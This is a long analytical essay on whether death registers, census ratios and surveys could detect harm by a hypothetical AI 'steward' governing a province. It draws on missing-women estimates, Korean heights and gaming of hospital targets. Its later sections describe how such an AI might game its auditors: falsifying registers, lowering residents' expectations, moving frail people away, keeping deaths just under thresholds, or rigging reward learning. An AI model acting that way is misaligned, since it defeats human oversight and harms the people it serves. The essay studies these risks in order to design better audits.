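Sen's calculation for India used the African ratio as its baseline. His 1992 article *Missing women* applied the same method to China, which had about 94 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in sub-Saharan Africa. The number missing is M × (r* − r), where M is the number of men, r is the actual ratio of women to men and r* is the ratio expected without discrimination. China's 1990 census counted about 585 million men and 549 million women. At a ratio of 1.02 there would have been 597 million women, so about 48 million were missing.

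The answer depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Women expected per 100 men | Women missing in China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 36 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 102 | 48 million |
| Europe and North America | 106 | 71 million |

Each additional woman per hundred men in the baseline adds nearly six million to the total. Europe and North America are a poor baseline because their populations are older, and women increasingly outnumber men at higher ages. Africa has a younger population, but fewer boys are born there for every hundred girls than in Asia, so using it as the baseline raises the expected number of women.

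In *Excess Female Mortality and the Balance of the Sexes in the Population*, the demographer Ansley Coale (1991) tried to avoid using another continent's sex ratio. He started from a normal ratio at birth, applied model life tables, which give typical death rates by age and sex for populations with little discrimination, and adjusted for population growth. He estimated that about 60 million women were missing across the most affected countries, including 29 million in China, compared with Sen's total of more than 100 million. Stephan Klasen (1994) objected in *"Missing Women" Reconsidered* that Coale's life tables drew on parts of European history in which girls were also treated worse, so the baseline already included some discrimination. His own estimate was 89 million. Using newer censuses, Klasen and Claudia Wink (2003) raised it to about 101 million in *"Missing Women"*, including roughly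 41 million in China.

Researchers have also argued about the cause. In 2005 the economist Emily Oster proposed that hepatitis B, which seemed to make parents more likely to have sons, accounted for about three quarters of China's missing women. Ming-Jen Lin and Ming-Ching Luoh then examined about three million births in Taiwan and found that a mother's infection had almost no effect on her child's sex. Oster and three colleagues found no effect in Chinese data and withdrew the explanation. Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy (2016) showed that some of the missing girls were alive. Many families in China had registered daughters late, so girls absent from the birth figures appeared in later censuses as teenagers or adults.

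The estimates for China range from about 29 to 48 million, and part of the shortfall comes from faulty records. But even the lowest estimate is very large, and researchers could argue about the causes of the shortfall only because census data had revealed it. An auditor might likewise find an unusual death rate or sex ratio but need a decade to interpret it, and the first explanation might be wrong.

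The Indian evidence shows most clearly that people's reports did not reveal a problem that was visible in death rates. According to Sen, Indian girls and women in the early 1990s had higher death rates than males until the age of 35 or 40, except in the first few months after birth. Yet women typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. They also used hospitals less, including in the major cities. When interviewers asked rural women about inequality between the sexes, few saw any. Some commentators took this as proof that there was none, and said that raising the question would disturb the harmony of village life. Sen thinks this sense of harmony helped the inequality persist.

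The ratio had been getting worse for most of a century, from about 97 women per 100 men in India in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981, according to Sen. It also varied widely between states in the 1980s, with 87 or 88 women per 100 men in Haryana and Punjab and 103 in Kerala. Migration affects sex ratios as well as deaths do, and Kerala's was probably higher partly because some men had left to work abroad.

Deaths can be miscounted too, depending on whom the researchers ask. After the 1943 famine, one survey asked people who were receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and their answers suggested that the famine had killed more men than women. Sen noticed that most of the people at the food kitchens were women. A woman usually has more male than female immediate relatives, because she has a husband and no wife, so these respondents were bound to report more dead men. Fuller records suggest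 that men and women died in roughly their usual proportions.

More recent work has looked at which women are missing. VoxDev's *Missing unmarried women* (2015) argues that being unmarried, especially through widowhood, substantially raises women's death rates relative to men's in developing countries. McCaig's *Can gender inequality kill?* (2020) describes research by the economist Rossella Calvi on Indian women aged 45 and over, who die at higher rates than women of their age elsewhere. Calvi used household spending data to estimate each family member's share of resources. Women's share falls after their childbearing years, a decline that a measure assuming equal sharing would have missed. This decline could help explain the deaths.

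Since the 1980s, ultrasound scans have allowed many parents to abort female fetuses. Sen noted in 2003 that girls' chances of survival had improved in many countries while fewer girls were being born, so the overall ratio of females to males had hardly changed. Anyone who watched only that ratio would have missed both the improvement and the new form of discrimination.

### Heights in the two Koreas

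North Korea's government has worked hard to shape what its citizens believe, whereas no government set out to make the women of rural India content with less. The North Korean state controls the schools, the broadcasters and most travel, and it teaches children a song about having nothing to envy in the world.

In *Recent growth of children in the two Koreas*, Daniel Schwekendiek and Sunyoung Pak (2009) combined body measurements from both countries and found that North Korean preschool children were up to 13 centimetres shorter and 7 kilograms lighter than South Korean children. The baseline for this comparison is unusually good because Korea was one country until 1945, and its people had similar ancestors and ate similar food. Genes are therefore unlikely to explain a gap that opened within two or three generations.

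The gap reflects improvement in the South as well as what went wrong in the North. South Koreans became much richer, and South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896, the largest gain researchers have found in any country. If the South had stayed poor, its children would be shorter and the North would look better by comparison. An auditor who compared a steward's province with a thriving neighbour would have the same difficulty separating harm from a missed improvement.

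Most of the measurements came from surveys that the North Korean government ran together with United Nations agencies after the famine of the 1990s. Refugees who reached South Korea provided others, though many of them came from the poor north-eastern provinces and may have been shorter than the average North Korean. The joint surveys found that 62% of young children were stunted (very short for their age) in 1998 and 19% in 2017. It is somewhat reassuring that a government so concerned with its image allowed the 1998 result, but it needed food aid at the time and had a reason to show that its children were hungry.

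Korea is the closest of these cases to the one that worries people about a steward, because a single authority influenced both living conditions and beliefs. But children's heights can't be compared with what people reported, because there is no trustworthy survey of how satisfied North Koreans were with their food. People who complained risked prison, so their silence could have come from fear as easily as from contentment. The heights do show that years of official praise for the country's food supply did not make the children taller, and the third step of the proposed check depends on this.

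### How quickly death rates respond

A measure that takes thirty years to change would be of little use for checking a governing AI that changes policy every month. Adult height is this slow because it mostly reflects what people ate as children. In *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998), Sen used the example of Russia to answer the objection that death rates also change too slowly to judge a government's current policies. He argued that economists should pay more attention to death rates because people value being alive, because they need to be alive to do anything else they value, and because low death rates tend to accompany other good things.

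Russia recorded about 1.6 million deaths in 1989 and 2.3 million in 1994, while its population hardly changed. *Causes of Declining Life Expectancy in Russia* (Francis Notzon and colleagues, 1998) reports that men's life expectancy fell from 63.8 to 57.7 years between 1990 and 1994, and women's from 74.4 to 71.2. More than three quarters of the decline came from deaths between the ages of 25 and 64, so an ageing population can't explain it. Heart disease, accidents and violence accounted for most of the decline, and alcohol played a large part.

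The baseline exaggerates the change somewhat. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had reduced deaths in the second half of the 1980s, and some of the people who died after 1990 would probably have died earlier without it. Even so, a six-year fall in men's life expectancy over four years is more than fast enough for an auditor to notice.

But Russia is evidence of how quickly death rates can respond to harm, not of whether they can reveal harm that people don't report. *Lost in Transition* (Easterlin 2009) found that life satisfaction in the former communist countries fell steeply in the early 1990s as their economies collapsed. Russians knew that things were going badly and told interviewers so. The rise in deaths was also huge. A governing AI with slightly wrong values would presumably cause a much smaller rise, which would be harder to tell from ordinary variation.

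In *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans in the 21st century*, Anne Case and Angus Deaton (2015) studied people aged 45 to 54. The death rate among white non-Hispanic Americans of this age had fallen by about 2% a year for two decades. After 1998 it began to rise, from about 382 deaths per 100,000 people in 1999 to 415 in 2013, while death rates for the same age group kept falling in countries such as France, Germany and Britain. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease caused most of the rise. Case and Deaton calculated that 96,000 fewer people would have died by 2013 if the rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and almost half a million fewer if it had kept falling as before.

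The rise had gone on for some fifteen years before the paper drew wide attention to it. The government published the death figures every year, so slow or dishonest registration did not cause the delay. National life expectancy kept improving until 2014, which hid the trend in one group, and few people had divided the figures by the right ages and ethnic groups. In the invented province, deaths among the over-eighties would show the error much sooner than the death rate of the whole population, but only if somebody looked at them separately.

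Case and Deaton's figures also needed a correction. Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach (2016) pointed out in *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends* that the average age of people between 45 and 54 had risen as the baby boom generation moved through the group. Older people die more often, so part of the increase in the death rate would have happened without any change in health. After adjusting for this, they found that the death rate rose until about 2005 and then stayed roughly level. The contrast with other rich countries remained, since rates there had fallen substantially.

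People in this group also knew that their health was bad. In the surveys that Case and Deaton used, the share who called their health excellent or very good fell by nearly seven percentage points between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and more people reported pain. An analyst who followed these answers closely could have found the problem without death records.

A death rate can also improve without a similar improvement in general health. *Distribution of self-reported health in India* notes that narrow government programmes have changed infant and maternal death rates without similarly changing the health of the wider population. Those rates cover only part of the population, and a government can improve them with a few targeted measures, such as better care during pregnancy.

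### When self-reports predict death well

Much research supports simply asking people how they are. Researchers usually ask them to rate their health from excellent to poor. Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini reviewed 27 such studies in 1997. According to *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India*, they found that in the great majority the answers helped to predict who would die, even after the researchers accounted for other information. Karen DeSalvo and colleagues (2006) combined the results of later studies and found that people who answered "poor" were almost twice as likely to die during the follow-up period as people who answered "excellent".

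People may notice changes that doctors have not yet diagnosed, and they can weigh many small problems together. Their reports also capture suffering that isn't fatal. Bora and Saikia (2015), in *Gender Differentials in Self-Rated Health and Self-Reported Disability among Adults in India*, describe a pattern in rich countries, where women live longer than men but report worse health. If these women have more arthritis or migraine than men do, their reports are right and describe illness that death rates miss. *Health* grants this point for pain, since nobody can sensibly tell people who feel pain that they have none. An auditor who discarded the surveys would therefore lose this information.

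Still, an answer can predict death very well within one population and be useless for comparing that population with its own past. In the model that Chen and Mahal use to explain this, each person has a true level of health, H*, and a set of cut-points, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, that divide one answer from the next. Someone says "good", for example, if H* lies between τ₂ and τ₃. The predictive studies mostly ask whether people with a lower H* give worse answers than other people in the same study. They will, as long as everyone uses roughly similar cut-points, wherever those cut-points are.

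Suppose three residents of the province have health scores of 40, 60 and 80, and each calls their health "good" if they score at least 50. Two of them do. The steward's policies then lower every score by 20 points, and its leaflets lower the residents' threshold for "good" from 50 to 30. The same two residents still say "good", and the third is still the most likely to die. A study would find that self-rated health predicts death as well after the change as before it, even though everyone is sicker.

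Chen and Mahal acknowledge a related limit in their method. It can detect cut-points that move by different amounts, but if they all move together, it can't separate a change in standards from a real difference in health. Researchers can try to anchor the scale by asking people to rate fictional patients as well as themselves. If residents used to rate the health of a fictional bedridden woman as "poor" and now rate the same description as "fair", their standards have probably dropped. Chen and Mahal point out that this works only when people judge the fictional patients by the same standards as themselves. It also requires someone to have asked for these ratings before the standards changed.

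None of these populations lived under an authority that could influence wants as closely as a steward might. Custom and poor schooling shaped what people expected in Bihar, but nobody tailored the message to each family. Even in North Korea, people met traders from China and watched smuggled South Korean films. The people who did the measuring also had their own standards. Sen knew how long people lived in Kerala and how often Americans complained of the same diseases, so he could see that people in Bihar reported too little illness. If one steward governed all three places and trained their doctors, the death registers might still be accurate, but researchers would have no independent population to compare them with.

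## What happened when health indicators became targets

The officials who counted deaths in India, Russia and the United States had little to gain from any particular result. Hospitals have more to gain when their income or reputation depends on a death rate, and there may be an easier way to lower that rate than by improving care.

Two well-known laws describe what tends to happen when an indicator becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his in response to the British government's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets. As Bevan and Hood explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control, because people act differently when they know how others will use their data. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, an essay from the 1970s, the psychologist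 Donald Campbell argued that heavy reliance on a social indicator corrupts the indicator and distorts the work it was meant to monitor. If a government ranks schools by test scores, Goodhart's law implies that the scores will become a worse guide to what pupils know. Under Campbell's law, the pupils may also learn less, because their teachers spend the year on test practice.

Deaths look harder to fake than test scores, so they are a stricter test of both laws. But doctors and managers have found at least four ways to improve such figures without improving care. Hardly any of these required changing what patients wanted.

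### Choosing which patients count

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more about that patient's condition than the database records. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by turning away people who were more likely to die than their records suggested.

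Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of these, 900 have a 2% risk of dying if they have the operation, and the other 100 have a 20% risk with it and a 40% risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 38 people die, a rate of 3.8%. If they turn away the sickest 100, the death rate among operated patients falls to 2%, but 58 people die in all.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in the insurance records of the great majority of older Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years. Their design relies on the fact that a surgeon can decline to do a bypass, which is usually planned, while a heart attack is an emergency and the patient nearly always stays at the hospital that first receives them. Report cards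 on bypass surgery should therefore hardly affect which patients are in the heart attack group. The researchers measured how ill patients had been beforehand by their hospital bills and days in hospital from the previous year.

| Estimated effect of the report cards | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before treatment | About 4–5% lower | No decline |
| Deaths within a year | 1.0–1.2 percentage points lower | About 0.45 percentage points higher |

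Report cards did not improve outcomes for heart-attack patients, whom surgeons could not select, and may have worsened them. Earlier studies of New York had concluded that report cards saved lives, but they followed only bypass patients. The evidence that more heart-attack patients died is weak, since the increase is small relative to a death rate of about 33% and could be chance. The evidence that they became sicker is stronger. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points, from about 9%. Hospitals performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier people. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

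The report cards had some good effects too. Very ill heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The study covers at most four years of each programme, and over a longer period weak surgeons might have improved or stopped operating.

The surgeons improved their scores by turning patients away, which changed who was in the sample. They could do this whatever the patients thought, and those turned away presumably still wanted treatment. A steward could similarly lower the death rate among people over eighty by moving its frailest residents to another province.

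Audit use means that an outsider inspects an indicator to judge how well someone is doing, while target use means that the indicator determines a reward, such as a surgeon's pay, or helps to train an AI system. New York published its figures but did not tie surgeons' pay to them, which is fairly close to audit use. Surgeons responded anyway, because a few unexpected deaths could put them at the bottom of a public ranking. An auditor who promises only to look at a steward's death rates may therefore still give the steward a reason to manage those rates.

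### Reclassifying deaths and delays

The hospital standardised mortality ratio is a standard measure of whether too many patients die in English hospitals. It divides the number of deaths by the number a statistical model predicts from the patients' ages and illnesses, then multiplies the result by 100. Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, had a ratio of 127 in 2005–6, or 27% more deaths than predicted. Its managers largely blamed poor record-keeping, but investigators later found that patients had suffered appalling neglect.

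The dispute over record-keeping centred on palliative care, which aims to keep dying patients comfortable. The model assigns these patients a high risk of death, so recording more patients as palliative raises the expected number of deaths. Suppose 500 patients die at a hospital with 400 expected deaths, which gives a ratio of 125. If the hospital records 200 of its patients as palliative, and this raises the predicted risk for each of them from 20% to 70%, expected deaths rise to 500 and the ratio falls to 100, although the same people have died.

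In 2008 Mid Staffordshire and several other hospitals began to record many more patients as palliative. Critics suspected them of doing this to improve their scores. But there was new guidance on the palliative code, and the old records may have missed people who were dying. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues argued in *Evidence of Methodological Bias in Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratios* (2009) that differences in how hospitals recorded illness could make the ratio's adjustment misleading. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, warned that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from such figures. The ratio couldn't settle whether hospitals had manipulated their records, because it was calculated partly from those records.

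Relatives of patients at Stafford complained, and some started a campaign group, so adaptive preferences do not explain what went wrong there. The managers knew about the complaints and a worrying death rate, but found reasons to discount both.

The English government also set targets for waiting times. From 2001 it gave health care organisations annual star ratings based on about fifty kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked public shaming or losing their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In unaltered records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had shortened times slightly over the limit. Services also differed in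 what they counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

Hospitals had to find each admitted emergency patient a bed within twelve hours. According to Bevan and Hood, some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Patients provided one of the best checks on the official figures. In 2004–5 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had been there for less than four hours. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. The survey asked them about a fact rather than their satisfaction. Here people's own reports helped to expose a misleading administrative record, the reverse of what Sen found in Bihar.

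Doctors in Cuba work under government targets for infant mortality, the share of babies who die before their first birthday. For years, Cuba's official rate was lower than that of the United States, a much richer country. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, argue that manipulated data account for part of this success. Their main evidence, reprinted by Econlib, is the ratio of late fetal deaths, which happen in the womb towards the end of pregnancy, to early neonatal deaths, which happen soon after birth. Only early neonatal deaths count towards infant mortality. Cuba had six late fetal deaths for each early neonatal death, while other countries with suitable data had between 1.04 and 3.03.

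At Cuba's ratio of six to one, 700 such deaths would be 600 before birth and 100 after it. If the true ratio were three to one, there would be 525 before birth and 175 after, so doctors would have recorded 75 babies who lived briefly as stillbirths. Corrections of this kind raise Cuba's infant mortality from the official 5.79 per 1,000 births to between 7.45 and 11.16.

Excellent care for newborns could also produce a high ratio, because it reduces deaths after birth without necessarily preventing those before it. A reader of Econlib suggested that frequent examinations in pregnancy may also raise the ratio by detecting more fetal deaths. These effects would have to be very large to produce a ratio twice the highest found elsewhere, so some reclassification seems likely, but the ratio alone can't show how much.

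Berdine and colleagues also accuse Cuban doctors of changing who is counted in the statistics by pressing women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. They calculate that if 5% of Cuban abortions happened for this reason, correcting for both these abortions and the reclassified deaths would lower men's life expectancy by between 1.46 and 1.79 years. Correcting for the reclassified deaths alone would lower it by about half a year at most. The larger correction is much less certain because the 5% is an assumption. If doctors did pressure women, they overrode the women's wishes without needing to change them.

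### Moving events past a deadline

Darryl Young suffered brain damage and never woke up after a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in September 2018. ProPublica's *Audio Shows Hospital Kept Vegetative Patient on Life Support to Boost Survival* (2019) describes recordings of staff meetings in which Mark Zucker, the director of the transplant programme, told colleagues that they needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, when a report on survival rates was due. Zucker also advised them not to offer the family comfort care until September, a year after the operation.

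American regulators judged transplant programmes largely by the share of patients alive after a year. Newark had transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients had died within a year, a survival rate of 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered the rate to 81.6%, when the national figure was 91.5%. A programme that fell too far below its expected rate could lose its public insurance funding, and more than twenty had in the previous decade. In the same meetings, Zucker called the plan unethical but defended it, arguing that the hospital could not save future patients if the programme closed.

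ProPublica found that the hospital appeared to have let the statistic influence the care of at least four patients. On one recording, a surgeon recalled a lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died the same day. The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant. Federal inspectors later concluded that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", which the hospital disputed, according to ProPublica's follow-up on the family's lawsuit. Young died in September 2022, almost four years after the transplant.

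The record of Young's survival was accurate, and an independent registrar would also have recorded that he was alive after a year. But one-year survival had become a poor guide to whether the transplant had done him any good.

This case comes closer to involving preferences than the other hospital cases do. Young had appointed his sister Andrea to make medical decisions for him. The team avoided telling her about comfort care, an option she might have chosen, but it did not try to change what she wanted. Her silence about comfort care was therefore no evidence that she opposed it, just as the families in the invented province couldn't miss home-care visits they had never heard of. But she was far from content. She kept asking for meetings, and she borrowed neurology textbooks from a library so that she could ask the doctors better questions.

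To meet a four-hour deadline, some English hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because the wait counted only from when patients came in. This may have delayed help for other people who needed those ambulances. Doctors also reported in surveys that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times.

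### Meeting a target at the expense of its purpose

A major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. New patients did see a doctor sooner, so the hospital had no need to falsify waiting times, but the patients harmed were those waiting for follow-ups, whose waits did not affect the score.

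Some family doctors responded similarly to a rule that patients should get an appointment within 48 hours. They stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead, which met the target but prevented patients from booking a visit for the following week. Ambulance services faced strong allegations that they had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. If they did, the average improved while rural patients waited longer.

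A target can also discourage progress. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory manager who did extremely well would face a much harder target the next year. Sensible managers therefore beat the plan only slightly. Bevan and Hood cite evidence of the same habit in British health care costs in the 1990s. If an auditor based a steward's baseline on the steward's own recent results, the steward would have a similar reason to hold back.

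Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well. Care might have worsened where nobody measured it, staff might have met the target as written but defeated its purpose, or the figures might be false. They couldn't estimate how common each outcome was in England because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the partial studies they collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed the figures.

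### Targets that improved care

The English targets also achieved much of what the government wanted. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patient in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. This comparison makes it unlikely that waits fell in England only because medicine was improving everywhere. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the health journalist Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the targets worked.

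Some of those official figures were wrong, but the patient surveys moved in the same direction. The share of emergency patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002–3 to 77% two years later. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) estimated the effects of the targets by comparing the countries of the United Kingdom. They concluded that waits had fallen, and did not find that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health. This is hard to reconcile with what happened to the eye patients, unless such cases were too few to affect the averages.

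In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour limit shortened the waits of the patients it affected by 19 minutes and reduced their death rate by 14%. A target can therefore save lives even while it distorts medical decisions, as this one did by leading doctors to admit more people to wards than they otherwise would have.

Waiting times may have been an unusually good choice of target. Delay is bad for many patients, so cutting it helps them even when hospitals do it for a star rating. Patients also know when they have waited too long, and they wanted shorter waits as the government did, which added to the pressure on hospitals. A steward that had taught people to expect long waits would face less pressure from patients.

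Cuba's record also survives much of the criticism. *The virtues of repression* (2018), a reply to Berdine and colleagues, accepts that doctors may have manipulated data and coerced patients, but notes that Cuban health remains excellent by world standards even after the proposed corrections. In a later editorial, *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, Geloso, Berdine and Powell agree that the results are strong and object mainly to how Cuba achieves them. They describe doctors confining pregnant women to maternity homes against their will, because a mother's behaviour might cause the doctors to miss their target. They also note that Cuba does less well on maternal than on infant mortality. Infant mortality could be low for good medical reasons and still be a poor guide to how the state treats women.

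Cuba's infant mortality rate has since risen sharply. CEPR's *New Report Shows That Hardening of US Sanctions on Cuba Since 2017* puts the increase between 2018 and 2025 at 148% and attributes most of it to American sanctions. UN Geneva (2026) reported in June that the rate was 9.9 per 1,000 births, and that the country had long daily blackouts and a severe shortage of medicines. Whatever the cause, this large deterioration appeared in the statistics despite years of pressure to meet a target, though a small one might have been easier to hide.

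### Which counts were hardest to corrupt

The figures that were hardest to manipulate covered everybody at risk and required little judgement to record. Surgeons could change the death rate of bypass patients by declining to operate, but they could not control who had a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not only those who receive a certain treatment. Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017), in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, similarly propose adding late fetal deaths to infant deaths. In the example of 700 deaths, it would no longer matter whether doctors recorded 100 or 175 of them as happening after birth. But the combined figure would still leave out the abortions.

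Total deaths from all causes in a whole population are even harder to manipulate, because nobody has to decide what a person died of, whether they were a palliative patient or which hospital was responsible. A hospital that delays ten deaths from December to January every year lowers its total only in the first year, because each later year begins with ten deaths from the year before. Falsifying the total would also require hiding deaths from relatives, undertakers and pension offices. Dranove and colleagues took their death dates from records that the Social Security Administration had validated, so a hospital could not improve its results by misreporting who had died.

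The remaining way to lower the total is to keep people alive, which is usually what everyone wants. Darryl Young's case is an exception, and a steward under pressure to reduce deaths could create many more like it. The steward could also encourage frail people to leave the province, so auditors would need to track everyone who lived there at the start, including those who moved away.

Broad counts include so many people that they are harder to game but also less sensitive. About 16% of older heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year in 1994. If the death rate among those bypass patients had risen by one percentage point, the rate among all older heart-attack patients would have risen by only about 0.16 points, and the rate for the whole population by far less. Total deaths would not have revealed the harm to the eye patients, who went blind but did not die. In *Have targets improved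 performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood class mortality as a "tin opener", an imperfect measure that can raise false alarms and miss real failures. They contrast it with "dials" such as waiting times, which are good enough to read directly. An imperfect measure like mortality may be enough for the proposed check.

Auditors have to use welfare indicators before the governing AI learns how to avoid suspicion. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician later showed that routine monitoring of deaths in each practice, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that monitoring would have worked if Shipman had known the threshold for investigation, since he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. He could have kept deaths in his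 practice just below the threshold, while innocent doctors whose patients' death rates were high by chance came under investigation.

They recommend that governments publish their methods but keep some details of the monitoring uncertain until afterwards, audit the underlying data, and send inspectors on random visits. Visits can reveal things that no one has thought to count. When inspectors visit nursing homes in the United States and Australia, at least one member of staff almost always gives them a useful tip. A steward whose own systems provided most of the care and kept most of the records would have far fewer employees who could give such tips.

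## Mathematical models of detection and of optimised measures

The hospital cases don't show how small an error a death register could reveal, or how much harm a steward could do by pursuing an incomplete list of goods. Simple models can help answer both questions.

### Which measures a steward can reach

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what influences what. In the invented province, arrows run from the steward's policy to home care, from care to health, from health to deaths, and from deaths to the death register. The policy also affects what people expect, through leaflets and conversations with families. Care and expectations both affect the satisfaction survey, so the steward can raise the survey score by lowering expectations.

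People's wants and expectations affect the register only through behaviour that changes their health, so changing them can alter how many people die but not how accurately the register counts deaths. If a family stops calling the doctor about weight loss because it seems normal, more people may die, and the register will count those deaths correctly. If the steward persuades people to give up smoking, the register will count the lower number of deaths correctly too.

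The register is also vulnerable if the steward runs the registry office, because the steward's policy can then affect the record without affecting anyone's health. The steward could delay entries, or lose the records of people who have no relatives. An independent registrar would remove this direct effect.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether an AI system could gain by influencing a variable in such a diagram. They add the system's decision and its utility, the score it tries to maximise, to the diagram. They prove that a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to the utility. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. Posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system might show posts that stir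 strong emotions and make users' clicks easier to predict.

As a remedy, they suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing those opinions. Developers could similarly train a model on surveys from before the steward took office and use it to score care by the standards people had then. Residents who still expected ten visits a week would rate the province's care at eight in year zero, six in year five and four in year ten, while the real survey rises from eight to ten. But the old standards would go out of date as medicine and families changed.

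The same test helps to distinguish using an indicator for audit from using it as a target. If developers reward the steward for a low death count, a chain leads through the register to its reward. The steward may then gain by improving care, by falsifying records, or by changing what people want, for example by making them less willing to refuse life support. If its reward does not depend on the register, these chains end with the auditor.

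But an audit with no consequences would be pointless. Suppose the auditors can have the steward replaced, after which it earns no reward. The steward's decisions then affect the register, the register affects the auditors' verdict, and the verdict affects how long the steward stays in office and so how much reward it earns.

Everitt and colleagues' test can't measure how strong an incentive is. A rare audit, for example, may give the steward a much weaker incentive than a daily score. The test also leaves out side effects. A steward with nothing to gain from low expectations might still lower them by accident.

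An AI system that is still learning what to aim for may also steer itself towards an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who chooses a career by asking one parent for advice. The child will score 10 for becoming a banker if the answer is "banker", but only 1 for becoming a doctor if the answer is "doctor", because that goal is harder to achieve. When the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, and Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process uninfluenceable. When the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother, which makes the process riggable. They show that a riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss on every goal it is considering in order to steer what it learns.

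An agent can still exploit the process without changing the average result. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is normally rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process counts as unriggable. But after the swap, the AI earns its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

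If a steward asked residents every ten years what good care means, after writing the leaflets they had read, the process would be riggable. The steward is supposed to affect how many people die, but it should not be able to affect whether the auditors count a death as a loss. A list based on what residents said before the steward took office would be uninfluenceable, because the steward could discover their answers but not change them. However, the list would also preserve any mistakes those residents made.

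### How large an error shows up in the death figures

Deaths vary from year to year by chance. If they happen independently, the yearly number has a standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, equal to the square root of the expected number. Suppose the province has about 8,900 residents over eighty. At 90 deaths per 1,000, the expected number is about 800 a year, with a standard deviation of about 28. A year with 900 deaths would be 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a year that high less than once in a thousand years.

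The error in the invented province would therefore be detectable. Its death rate of 98 per 1,000 in year five means 871 deaths, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. In year ten there would be 978 deaths, more than six standard deviations above the expected number.

A smaller error is much harder to find. A 1% excess adds only eight deaths a year. Over n years the extra deaths grow in proportion to n and the chance variation in proportion to √n, so the excess eventually becomes detectable. If E is the expected number of deaths a year and ε is the excess as a fraction of E, the excess reaches two standard deviations after 4/(ε²E) years.

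| Expected deaths a year | 10% excess | 1% excess | 0.1% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Within a year | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 8,000 | Within a year | 5 years | 500 years |
| 80,000 | Within a year | Within a year | 50 years |

In the smallest population, the 1% error would kill about 400 people before the excess deaths reached two standard deviations. Auditors would then have only about a 50% chance of seeing an excess that large, because random variation could lower the total. A threshold of two standard deviations would also produce a false alarm in about one year in 44 for each group, so an auditor who watched fifty separate groups would get roughly one false alarm a year.

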